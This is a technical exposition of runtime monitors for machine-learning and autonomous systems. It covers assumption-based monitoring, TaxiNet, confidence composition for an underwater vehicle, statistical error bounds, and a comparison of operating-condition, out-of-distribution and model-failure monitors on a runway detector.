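A monitor needs an assumption that sensors can test. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposes deriving this assumption from the system itself. Nobody can list everything a self-driving car may meet, but its designers know its controller and sensors, so they can work out what must be true of the traffic for the controller to be safe.

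If Φ is the specification, the task is to find an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ. Ψ should be as weak as possible, because an overly strict assumption causes unnecessary alarms. A monitor must be able to evaluate Ψ quickly. Ψ should also fail well before Φ does, so that the car has time to react.

In Seshia's example, an autonomous car travels at 20 m/s in an empty left lane. Five slower cars, A to E, are in the right lane, and any of them might change lanes. A laser scanner, assumed to be perfect, measures their positions and speeds. The autonomous car can stop within 40 metres. Cars C, D and E are farther away than that, so the car can avoid them whatever they do. For the two nearer cars, Seshia arrives at this assumption:

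$$v_A < 1 \text{ m/s} \quad\text{and}\quad v_B < 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

Both speeds are sideways speeds, and the monitor checks them with every sensor reading, a few milliseconds apart. Lanes are three metres wide and cars are two metres wide, which leaves a gap of one metre between neighbouring cars. At its limit, car A would close that gap in one second and car B in two seconds.

Seshia allows two seconds for the car to stop. But a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s averages 10 m/s, so it needs four seconds to cover 40 metres. In four seconds, car B could close the gap at just over 0.25 m/s, so the limit of 0.5 m/s is too high. A monitor could measure car B's speed perfectly and still give no warning before a collision, because the first premise is wrong.

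Seshia calls such reasoning tedious to do by hand, even in a small example, and wants algorithms to do it. One such algorithm, from his earlier joint work, handles a simplified road divided into squares, on which a car must keep another car in sight. It builds a graph of all the ways the other cars can force a failure. It then considers only moves that come at least a chosen number of steps before the failure, and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that would prevent every failure if ruled out. With a warning time of one step, it found three moves for the monitor to watch for. Seshia notes that the method is hard to extend to large problems.

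The specification may also need to change. The car should keep clear of every object, but the monitor has data only on objects the scanner has detected. Seshia therefore replaces "every object" with "every detected object, over the next two seconds". This change is safe only if the scanner detects every object. The example assumes that it does, and none of the monitors in the example checks this.

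### A monitor for a network that steers an aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues automatically generated an assumption for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet receives camera images and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

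The network is too complex to verify, so the researchers left it out and analysed the controller together with a model of the aircraft's motion:

1. They divided distance and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.
2. They checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct.
3. They let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and found every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation.
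4. They kept all the other sequences as the assumption.

An assumption that also included the aircraft's true position would be less restrictive. But the system uses the network because the true position is unavailable, so the researchers also generated a version that depends only on the estimates and can therefore run as a monitor.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is on the left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft is soon on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right. Now only a left turn is safe. If the next estimate is "centre, straight ahead", the controller would keep the aircraft going straight and it would leave the taxiway, so the monitor raises an alarm and the system aborts.

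The monitor can do this without a correct estimate because it tracks the commands. Its seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. It starts from a known position and calculates where each command must have taken the aircraft. This gives it an advantage over the network, which receives only images, but makes it dependent on the model of motion. On an icy taxiway, the aircraft might not turn as the model predicts, and the calculated position would be wrong.

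No comparable calculation exists for the screening classifier, because one patient's diagnosis does not determine the next patient's. The aircraft's specification is also looser. The monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, and many wrong estimates do not take it off. For example, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left.

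A model checker confirmed that the aircraft, as modelled, never violates its limits with the monitor in place. The monitor also stayed small when the researchers used finer ranges. With 303 possible estimates, it had 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate. The drawback is the number of alarms. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of at least one alarm approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor thus keeps the aircraft safe partly by stopping it, which is acceptable on a taxiway but not in the air.

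### Confidence in assumptions that no sensor can observe

Some assumptions concern quantities that a system can only infer. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) has each monitor estimate the probability that its assumption holds, and then combines the estimates.

They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle is safe if it will stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. Formal verification had shown that it is safe under two assumptions:

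- **Position:** the vehicle's current distance and heading belong to the set for which the proof succeeded.
- **Model:** the vehicle moves, and its sensors measure, as the mathematical model predicts, up to a known error.

The position monitor keeps many guesses about distance and heading and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Its confidence is the share of the total weight held by guesses inside the proven set. The model monitor tests whether the last four observations are consistent with the model.

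The researchers then calibrated each monitor. If the two assumptions are independent, multiplying the monitors' confidences gives the probability that both hold, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

The vehicle is safe whenever both assumptions hold, so it is at least as likely to be safe as both assumptions are to hold. If a monitor does not overestimate the probability that both hold, it does not overestimate the probability of safety. It may underestimate safety, because the vehicle can stay safe when an assumption fails. In the simulation, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time when at least one assumption failed.

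The researchers ran 194 simulated missions, each requiring a sharp turn near the pipe. In about a third of them, a jammed fin limited the turn. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

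| Monitor | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model alone | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The product was only slightly better than the position monitor alone. The Bayesian combination ranked moments much better, but it needed training data that recorded both monitors and both assumptions together. Squaring the product, an option for operators who mainly fear overconfidence, removed the overconfidence on average. However, it also raised the calibration error to 0.24, because the monitor's confidence was often too low in safe situations.

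All these versions need examples in which somebody knows whether each assumption held. Assumption monitoring therefore still needs ground truth, but about the vehicle's position and motion, which a simulator can provide. At sea, nobody has that information, and murky water or a strong current could spoil the calibration unnoticed.

### When an assumption is the answer in disguise

A system may rely on different assumptions at different moments. In a related position paper, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, list six for an underwater vehicle that must also avoid obstacles:

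- *A*₁: the vehicle is in a state for which verification succeeded.
- *A*₂: it moves as the model predicts.
- *A*₃: the obstacle detector's distance error is bounded.
- *A*₄: the errors in distance and heading relative to the pipe are bounded.
- *A*₅: the detector misses no obstacle.
- *A*₆: the detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

Missed obstacles matter only while the detector reports nothing. False detections and distance errors matter only while it reports something. If *d* means "obstacle detected", the condition for safety is

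$$(\neg d \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \;\vee\; (d \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6)$$

The paper's printed formula exchanges *A*₅ and *A*₆, but its explanation supports this version.

Checking an assumption is an improvement only if the assumption is easier to check than the answer. *A*₅ and *A*₆ are not easier to check, because they assume that the detector's answer is right. A monitor for them has to decide whether an obstacle is there, which is the detector's own task, so it needs the same missing oracle.

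*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that infer distances and other safety conditions from images. Each monitor estimates how far the system is from violating a condition, then subtracts a margin so that the result is a valid lower limit with at least 90% probability. Setting the margin still required known true values, taken from 1,000 simulated runs or 1,066 recorded traffic scenes. In real driving data, one condition held at 62% of moments. The monitor that issued more certificates for this condition certified 33% of moments as safe, and 91% of those certificates were correct.

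The 90% guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means they come from the same distribution. Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenes at random from one collection, so their experiment was designed to meet this requirement. If a car enters another city, its runs there might not meet it.

### The first premise becomes statistical

Verification of the underwater vehicle covers every state that satisfies the assumptions. But a classifier has no specification to prove its answers against, and a test set supports only a claim about its average performance.

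Suppose an invented road-sign classifier gets 5% of 10,000 independent test images wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one. For *n* test cases and any margin ε,

$$P(\text{err}_s \geq \text{err}_{test} + \varepsilon) \;\leq\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where err*ₛ* is the error rate under the training distribution. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives

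$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10{,}000}} = 0.012$$

The true error rate is therefore at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence. The screening classifier had a test error of 15% on 1,000 patients, so its margin is 3.9 points and its limit is 18.9%.

The calculation requires that the developers finish the classifier before they look at the test set and that the cases be independent. If the 10,000 road-sign images came from 50 drives of 200 images each, images from the same drive could share the same weather and dirty lens. Only the drives would then be independent, so *n* would be 50, the margin would be 17 points, and the limit would rise from 6.2% to 22%.

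The first premise is now that if deployment images come from the training distribution, at most 6.2% of answers will be wrong on average, with 95% confidence. The chance of misreading a particular sign can be much higher. If one sign in twenty is a temporary sign at roadworks, a classifier that misreads all of these and reads every other sign correctly has an error rate of 5%. This is within the bound, even though the classifier misreads every temporary sign a driver meets at roadworks.

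### A monitor can refute the assumption but not confirm it

To establish the second premise, the monitor must show that deployment images come from the training distribution, meaning that both *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y* | *x*) are unchanged. Unlabelled images provide evidence only about *p*(*x*), so they cannot show that *p*(*y* | *x*) is unchanged. They could not determine accuracy for the same reason.

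The consequence is easy to express as a distance. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and deployment distributions give to the same event. "The classifier is wrong" is one such event, so

$$|\text{err}_t - \text{err}_s| \leq D$$

If the clinic knew that *D* was at most 3 points, it could add 3 points to the limit from Hoeffding's inequality and keep a useful guarantee. But a monitor without labels can observe only events that concern the inputs. These events can establish a lower bound on *D* but not an upper bound, because the labels may have changed as well.

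The screening classifier flagged 45% of patients in testing and flags 17% in operation. Ignoring sampling error, *D* is therefore at least 28 points, so the assumption of an unchanged distribution is false. Even if the flag rate had stayed at 45%, the distribution could still have changed in ways this comparison doesn't detect.

Formal monitors have the same asymmetry. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta describe a monitor that assumes the system follows a given model. Their example is a water heater that should reach 100 degrees after someone switches it on. The monitor can observe the temperature and the switch but not the heater's internal faults. In the model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater works, and a fault switches the heater off permanently.

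Suppose the switch is on and the temperature goes from 0 to 20 and then to 10. An ordinary monitor would have to wait, because the water might still reach 100 degrees later. A monitor that has the model can infer that the heater has failed for good and that the requirement is already violated.

The monitor has four possible verdicts: "conditionally true", "conditionally false", "inconclusive" and "out of model". It returns "out of model" when no behaviour of the model fits the observations, for instance if the temperature jumps by 50 degrees in one step. This verdict refutes the assumption. The two conditional verdicts hold only if the model is right, and no verdict can confirm that it is. An engineer with the wrong model could therefore receive "conditionally true" until the heater does something the model rules out.

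Refuting the assumption does not prove that the system has failed. The system meets its specification if *A* holds, but it may also meet it when *A* does not. In the screening example, the drop in the flag rate refutes the assumption, but if the cause is label shift, accuracy rises from 85% to 89%. The clinic no longer has reason to trust the old figure, but it does not yet know whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

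### Assumptions of the specification and of the training

The specification for the road-sign classifier might be "Return the type of the sign in the image". This assumes that the image contains exactly one sign and that the sign is upright. If there are two signs, no single answer is correct. If vandals have turned a "straight ahead" arrow by 90 degrees, it looks the same as a "turn right" arrow, and the specification does not determine which answer the classifier should give.

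The training adds more assumptions, because the developers used images from certain cameras, in which each type of sign appeared with a certain frequency. If the manufacturer installs a different camera, every image still has a correct label and a person can still read the sign, but the 6.2% limit applied to images from the old camera.

The two kinds of assumption need different repairs when they fail. If an image contains two signs, more training images do not help until somebody decides what the correct answer should be. For the new camera, the developers need labelled images from that camera but can leave the specification unchanged. A system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is designed to work, may include both kinds of assumption.

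A monitor can sometimes check the specification's assumptions on a single image, for example by counting the signs, though this requires another vision system, which can miscount. The camera type is easy to read from the vehicle's records. Checking assumptions about frequencies takes many images, because no single image can violate them. A thousand rare signs in a week would be evidence of a shift, even though one rare sign is not.

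An image can also look acceptable but violate an assumption about the world. *Analysis and Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems via Environmental Domain Knowledge & Modeling* (DeVries, Fredericks and Cheng, 2021) therefore models the environment separately from the system. Its monitors can detect when the environment departs from this model, even if the inputs appear valid under the system's specification. Engineers can then revise the environment model or the specification. The method can detect only violations of assumptions about the environment that someone has written down.

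### Four cases

An assumption can hold or fail, and the classifier's answer can be right or wrong. Suppose all the training images of the road-sign classifier came from clean lenses, and the assumption is that the lens is clean. Of 10,000 invented images in operation, 500 come from dirty lenses. The classifier is wrong on 5% of the clean images and 20% of the dirty ones:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
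|---|---|---|
| Lens clean | 9,025 images, such as a stop sign in plain view | 475 images, such as a sign half hidden by a branch |
| Lens dirty | 400 images, such as a stop sign whose eight sides are still visible | 100 images, such as a 30 limit that a smear turns into an 80 |

A perfect monitor for this assumption raises an alarm on all 500 dirty images and no others. It finds 100 of the 575 errors, or 17%, and 80% of its alarms are on images the classifier labeled correctly. The other 475 errors occur while the assumption holds and were already expected from the test result. The alarms are still useful to a reviewer, who finds errors four times as often among the dirty images as among the clean ones.

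A real monitor can also overlook a broken assumption. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the GPS program, one that reads numbers one after another and one that reads whole lines. They then break the assumption about the input in two ways:

| Change in the input | Program that reads numbers | Program that reads lines |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude to each reading | Mistakes the altitude for a time; the monitor soon raises alarms | Ignores the altitude; right distance |
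| The line breaks disappear | Does not use them; right distance | Reads only the first point; wrong distance, no alarm |

The assumption is false in all four combinations, but two of the distances are still right. In the worst combination, the line-reading program receives the entire journey as one line and discards everything after the first point. That point has a valid time, latitude and longitude, so the monitor detects no problem. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest putting the number of points at the end of the data so that the monitor can detect missing points.

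## Three boundaries: operating conditions, training data and model scope

The monitor for dirty lenses checked only one assumption, but a vision system in a car or an aircraft depends on many. Researchers in different fields have built monitors for different assumptions. Safety engineers check whether the designers planned for the current conditions. Machine-learning researchers check whether an input resembles the training data, or look inside the model for signs that it is failing.

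In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort these monitors by the boundary each one checks. They tested one monitor of each kind on the same neural network, which finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. A landing system can use the runway's position in the picture to calculate where the aircraft is. All three monitors check one picture at a time, whereas tests for gradual change need many pictures.

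### An input on each side of each boundary

The operating conditions for which a system is designed form its operational design domain (ODD). An input unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), and an input outside the model scope gets a wrong answer. Some invented pictures show both sides of each boundary:

| Boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The aircraft is two nautical miles from the runway | The aircraft is five nautical miles from the runway |
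| Training data | The picture is as bright as most training pictures | A low sun washes out the picture, though position and weather are permitted |
| Model scope | The detector marks the runway | The detector marks a straight road next to the runway |

A picture can be inside one boundary and outside another. The detector may still find the runway from five nautical miles away or in the washed-out picture. It may also wrongly mark the road in a picture whose position, weather and brightness are ordinary. Dario and colleagues call this mistake an in-distribution error. If a monitor checks only the conditions or the picture's familiarity, there is nothing to trigger an alarm.

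The boundary of the training data is also hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a ten-class classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These numbers don't determine the step at which the images become out-of-distribution. The model scope has an exact definition, but finding it requires the correct labels, so each monitor checks something easier to observe.

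### Rules on position and attitude

For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues define the ODD by four conditions. The runway has its usual painted markings, nothing hides it, the weather is clear daylight, and the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The landing cone consists of six ranges:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
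| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (tilt to the side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

The monitor works in three steps:

1. Read the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its attitude, meaning roll, pitch and yaw, from motion sensors.
2. Compare each of the six values with its range.
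3. Reject the picture if any value is outside.

The monitor accepts a picture taken when the aircraft is 1.5 nautical miles out, on a −3° path and otherwise level, but rejects one taken at a 12° roll, whatever the picture shows. This is runtime verification in the original sense, since the rules are explicit and engineers can verify the program that checks them.

The monitor in the experiment checks only part of the ODD, because the dataset records position and attitude but not weather. A foggy picture taken from a permitted position and attitude therefore passes, even though fog violates the conditions. The experiment also took position and attitude from the dataset's records, whereas a real monitor would get them from sensors, which have errors.

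### Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The training-data monitor examines the picture rather than the aircraft. Comparing whole pictures is difficult, so Dario and colleagues reduce each one to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Brightness measures the light, and saturation measures the strength of the colours. Entropy is higher when the pixel values are more varied, and the amount of edges is higher when neighbouring pixels often differ sharply.

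1. Calculate the four numbers for every training picture.
2. For each property, fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.
3. Find the limits beyond which the curve leaves only a small share of pictures, such as 1%.
4. In operation, calculate the same four numbers and reject the picture if any of them is outside its limits.

Suppose the brightness limits are 0.30 and 0.75. The monitor rejects a washed-out picture with a brightness of 0.84, even if the runway is easy to see.

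The monitor checks each property separately, so it accepts a picture whose brightness and saturation are each common in the training data but never occur together there. It also does not check what the picture shows, and a picture of a motorway can have the same four values as a picture of a runway. Detecting unfamiliar content usually requires another trained model.

### Ranges of internal features

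The model-failure monitor starts after the detector has processed the picture. It uses box abstraction, which records the internal values that accompany correct answers. For each object it detects, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, in the last layer before the output.

1. Run the detector on the training pictures and keep the features of the correct detections.
2. Sort these features into groups of similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm, *k*-means.
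3. For each group, record the smallest and largest value of every feature. These ranges form a box in the space of features.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if the features of a new detection are outside all the boxes.

An invented example with two features shows why the groups matter. Suppose the correct detections have the feature values (1, 2), (2, 3), (6, 7) and (7, 8). A single box around all four runs from 1 to 7 on the first feature and from 2 to 8 on the second, so it also contains (4, 5), even though that point resembles none of the four. With two groups, one box runs from (1, 2) to (2, 3) and the other from (6, 7) to (7, 8). The point (4, 5) is outside both and triggers an alarm.

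A single wrong detection at (12, 1) would stretch a box far into empty space. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommended in 2023 that developers leave out training examples the model gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across 54 test settings, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor detected from 75% to 77%, while the average share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68%. Dario and colleagues adopted this step.

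Many methods presented as OOD detectors also use the model's features or confidence. Dario and colleagues put these methods in the model-failure category, because an alarm based on internal features does not show whether the picture was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one. They use the name "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine just the inputs and related data.

### The runway experiment

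The pictures came from LARD, a public dataset of aircraft landings. Its training set contains 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 64% that were inside the landing cone. They divided these by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random division would have made validation too easy. This left 6,410 training pictures of 22 runways and 1,458 validation pictures of five others.

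The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that finds objects in a single pass. For testing, the researchers used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 further runways and kept those taken outside the landing cone.

The detector draws a rectangle to mark the runway. The researchers scored each rectangle by dividing the area it shared with the correct one by the total area the two covered, and they counted a score below 0.7 as a miss. This threshold is strict, since a rectangle of the right size shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores only 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. They counted a picture as an error if the detector missed the runway or marked something else as one.

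The operating-conditions monitor came first, then the training-data monitor, then the detector, and finally the model-failure monitor. Each could reject a picture. Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all *n* pictures:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{errors rejected}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{errors accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{correct results rejected}}{n}$$

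Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate.

### Ordinary pictures

Without a monitor, 20.2% of the pictures produced errors. The paper also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway in each picture, that implies misses in at least 21.9% of them, so the two figures are slightly inconsistent. The table gives the results for every combination of monitors, in per cent. Dario and colleagues do not report the last column, which is the safety gain divided by all rejections.

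| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.4 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Model failure | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 37.7 |
| Operating conditions + training data | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
| Operating conditions + model failure | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 26.7 |
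| Training data + model failure | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all pictures. They caught 9.7 of the 20.2 percentage points of errors, or 48%, but also rejected 31.1 points of pictures that the detector had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have caught 8.2 points of errors, only 1.5 fewer.

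The combined alarms were right 24% of the time, only slightly better than the 20.2% expected from random alarms. The operating-conditions monitor caught about 10 more errors than random rejection would have, and the training-data monitor caught about five more. Each rejected more than 400 pictures, so differences this small could easily be luck. The model-failure monitor was clearly better than chance, catching 88 errors where random rejection would have caught 47.

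An operator may care most about the error rate among the pictures that the monitors accept. Using all three monitors lowered it from 20.2% to 17.7%. The model-failure monitor alone lowered it to 18.1% and rejected only 10.6% of the pictures. On ordinary pictures, adding the other two monitors therefore reduced the error rate by less than half a percentage point and rejected many correct results.

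Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain, 9.7 points, is close to the sum of their individual gains, 12.7 points. This is weak evidence that the three monitors find different kinds of error. The gains of random monitors would also nearly add up, since random monitors would seldom reject the same pictures. Three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would have individual gains totalling 10.1 points and a combined gain of 8.6.

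The detector did almost equally well inside and outside the landing cone, with errors on 19.6% of pictures inside and 22.4% outside. But these measures don't take into account that the designers may vouch for the system only inside the cone. If so, an alarm from the operating-conditions monitor outside the cone is justified even when the detector is right.

The training-data monitor rejected 19.1% of these supposedly ordinary pictures. If its limits cut off 1% at each end of four properties, they should flag at most 8% of pictures from the training distribution. The rate is probably higher because 22 training runways do not cover the appearance of 79 others. If so, the monitor detected a real difference, but one that hardly affected the detector.

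### Damaged pictures

The researchers then altered the same test pictures with changes in brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. The recorded positions stayed the same, so only the other two monitors could respond. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the safety gain and the availability cost as percentages of all pictures. The residual hazard is the error rate minus the safety gain. The columns for correct alarms again follow from the published figures.

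| Change, severity | Errors | Training-data monitor | Its alarms that are right | Model-failure monitor | Its alarms that are right | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1 | 23.8 / 57.2 | 29.4 | 6.6 / 8.5 | 43.7 | 24.8 / 58.9 |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1 | 44.6 / 53.7 | 45.4 | 12.8 / 9.0 | 58.7 | 44.7 / 53.9 |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 60.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 | 67.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 |
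| Defocus 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 / 26.7 | 21.5 | 5.5 / 8.2 | 40.1 | 10.5 / 31.7 |
| Defocus 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 / 57.9 | 42.1 | 9.4 / 11.6 | 44.8 | 42.1 / 57.9 |
| Defocus 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 / 38.4 | 61.6 | 13.0 / 15.4 | 45.8 | 61.6 / 38.4 |
| Fog 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 / 31.1 | 22.3 | 5.0 / 7.6 | 39.7 | 11.5 / 35.1 |
| Fog 2 | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 25.3 | 5.7 / 8.6 | 39.9 | 21.1 / 60.2 |
| Fog 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 29.7 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 47.1 | 28.4 / 67.2 |
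| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 / 14.4 | 26.5 | 4.9 / 9.2 | 34.8 | 8.9 / 21.8 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 30.9 | 6.2 / 10.8 | 36.5 | 11.2 / 21.4 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 / 43.3 | 39.6 | 8.3 / 10.4 | 44.4 | 30.6 / 46.0 |
| Noise 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 32.0 | 3.9 / 11.4 | 25.5 | 31.9 / 67.9 |
| Noise 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 60.0 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 20.2 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
| Noise 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 81.6 | 4.7 / 8.5 | 35.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 |

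The training-data monitor had its best apparent result on strongly brightened pictures, where it left no errors because it rejected every picture. These included the 39.5% that the detector handled correctly, so the monitor's alarms were right exactly as often as random ones. Rejecting everything can still be the right decision when a detector fails on about 60% of pictures. The monitor detected the brightening but could not separate the pictures the detector would get wrong from those it would get right.

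This ability is useful when damaged pictures are mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are strongly brightened and the rest are ordinary. At the measured rates, the monitor raises 272 alarms, of which 97 (36%) are right, compared with an overall error rate of 24%. The advantage comes entirely from separating brightened pictures from ordinary ones.

With mild noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of pictures although the detector was still right on 68%. Noise probably makes neighbouring pixels differ and so pushes the amount of edges or the entropy past its limit long before the noise hides the runway. Dario and colleagues accept such losses because corrupted pictures should be rare. But the monitor also rejected 15 percentage points of correct results on ordinary pictures, which are common.

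Frosted blur has the opposite effect. At severity 2, the detector's error rate rose from its usual 20.2% to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of pictures, almost the same share as without blur. The detector was wrong on only 31% of the pictures the monitor rejected, compared with 39% for random rejection. The blur changed image features the detector needed, but it didn't change the four properties enough to make the monitor reject many more pictures.

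The model-failure monitor beat random rejection in ten of the fifteen rows. It did worse in the other five, most clearly under noise. At noise severity 2, 60% of pictures produced errors but only 20% of the monitor's alarms were right, so it mainly rejected pictures on which the detector still worked. This is probably because the monitor examines the features of detections. If noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, there may be no detection to examine, and so no alarm.

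Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out damaged pictures first, then using the model-failure monitor on the rest. The noise results support this order, but the frosted-blur results show that damaged pictures can pass the filter. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for errors

The runway results show a problem that Guérin and colleagues had already shown with image classifiers in 2023. Many researchers tested monitors by how well they distinguished the model's ordinary test images from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Guérin and colleagues asked whether monitors that did this well were also good at finding the model's errors.

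The experiments used three collections of small images and two network architectures. Each collection had nine sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Three sets contained new classes, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Three contained brightened, blurred or coarsened images, and three contained images that an algorithm had altered to mislead the network. Testing both architectures on every set gave 54 settings.

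They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every image to reject all OOD images and accept all others. With new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the classifier also made errors on ordinary test images. The share was lower for the other kinds of OOD image. Every rejected image from a new class was a classifier error, since the classifier had no label for that class. With damaged or manipulated images, the detector also rejected many that the classifier had labelled correctly.

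The share of errors caught also depends on how many OOD images the researchers include in the test. Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of ordinary images and is tested on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images of new classes. It makes 80 errors on the ordinary images and 1,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,080 errors, or 93%. If the test contains only 100 images of new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 180 errors, or 56%. In operation, new classes are usually much rarer than ordinary inputs, so the test result can greatly overstate the monitor's value.

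Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The monitors' ranking changed when the task changed from finding OOD images to finding errors. Box abstraction, for example, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore choose the wrong one for finding errors.

They recommended judging a monitor by the errors it finds. Three of them, Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, also worked on the runway experiment, which gives OOD monitors a limited role again. In that experiment, an OOD monitor checks for pictures that the training did not cover, and a separate monitor detects errors. This separation answers the objection that the two tasks had been confused, but it doesn't make the OOD monitor better at finding errors, as the runway figures show.

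Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose another supplement to OOD detection. Their network locates the corners of a runway. They break its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, many of which correspond to things a person can recognise, such as runway edges or painted markings. The monitor checks whether enough of the relevant patterns are present and discards the corner estimate if not. In one version it needed only 34 patterns, 78% of which responded to runway structure rather than the style of a particular image source. Unlike a single anomaly score, this check lets an engineer see which patterns were missing.

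The monitor achieved a ranking score of 0.96 (guessing scores 0.5) at distinguishing pictures containing the runway from pictures cropped to remove all four corners. No network could locate the corners in those crops. Wrong estimates are harder to detect when the runway is visible, and the experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect them. Half the test pictures had an average error above 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

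Valentin and colleagues also use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently. They mean that the expected patterns are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues mean that the answer is wrong. A picture can contain all the expected patterns and still lead to a wrong answer, so results under the two definitions are not comparable.

### Choosing the threshold

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Researchers often compare monitors across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one before the next problem arrives. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this choice depends on knowing the problem in advance.

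They combined the same three image collections and two architectures with four monitors, which gave 24 monitored systems, and tested each against nine threats such as blur, new classes and manipulated images. For every case they chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat that would appear in the test;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
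- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

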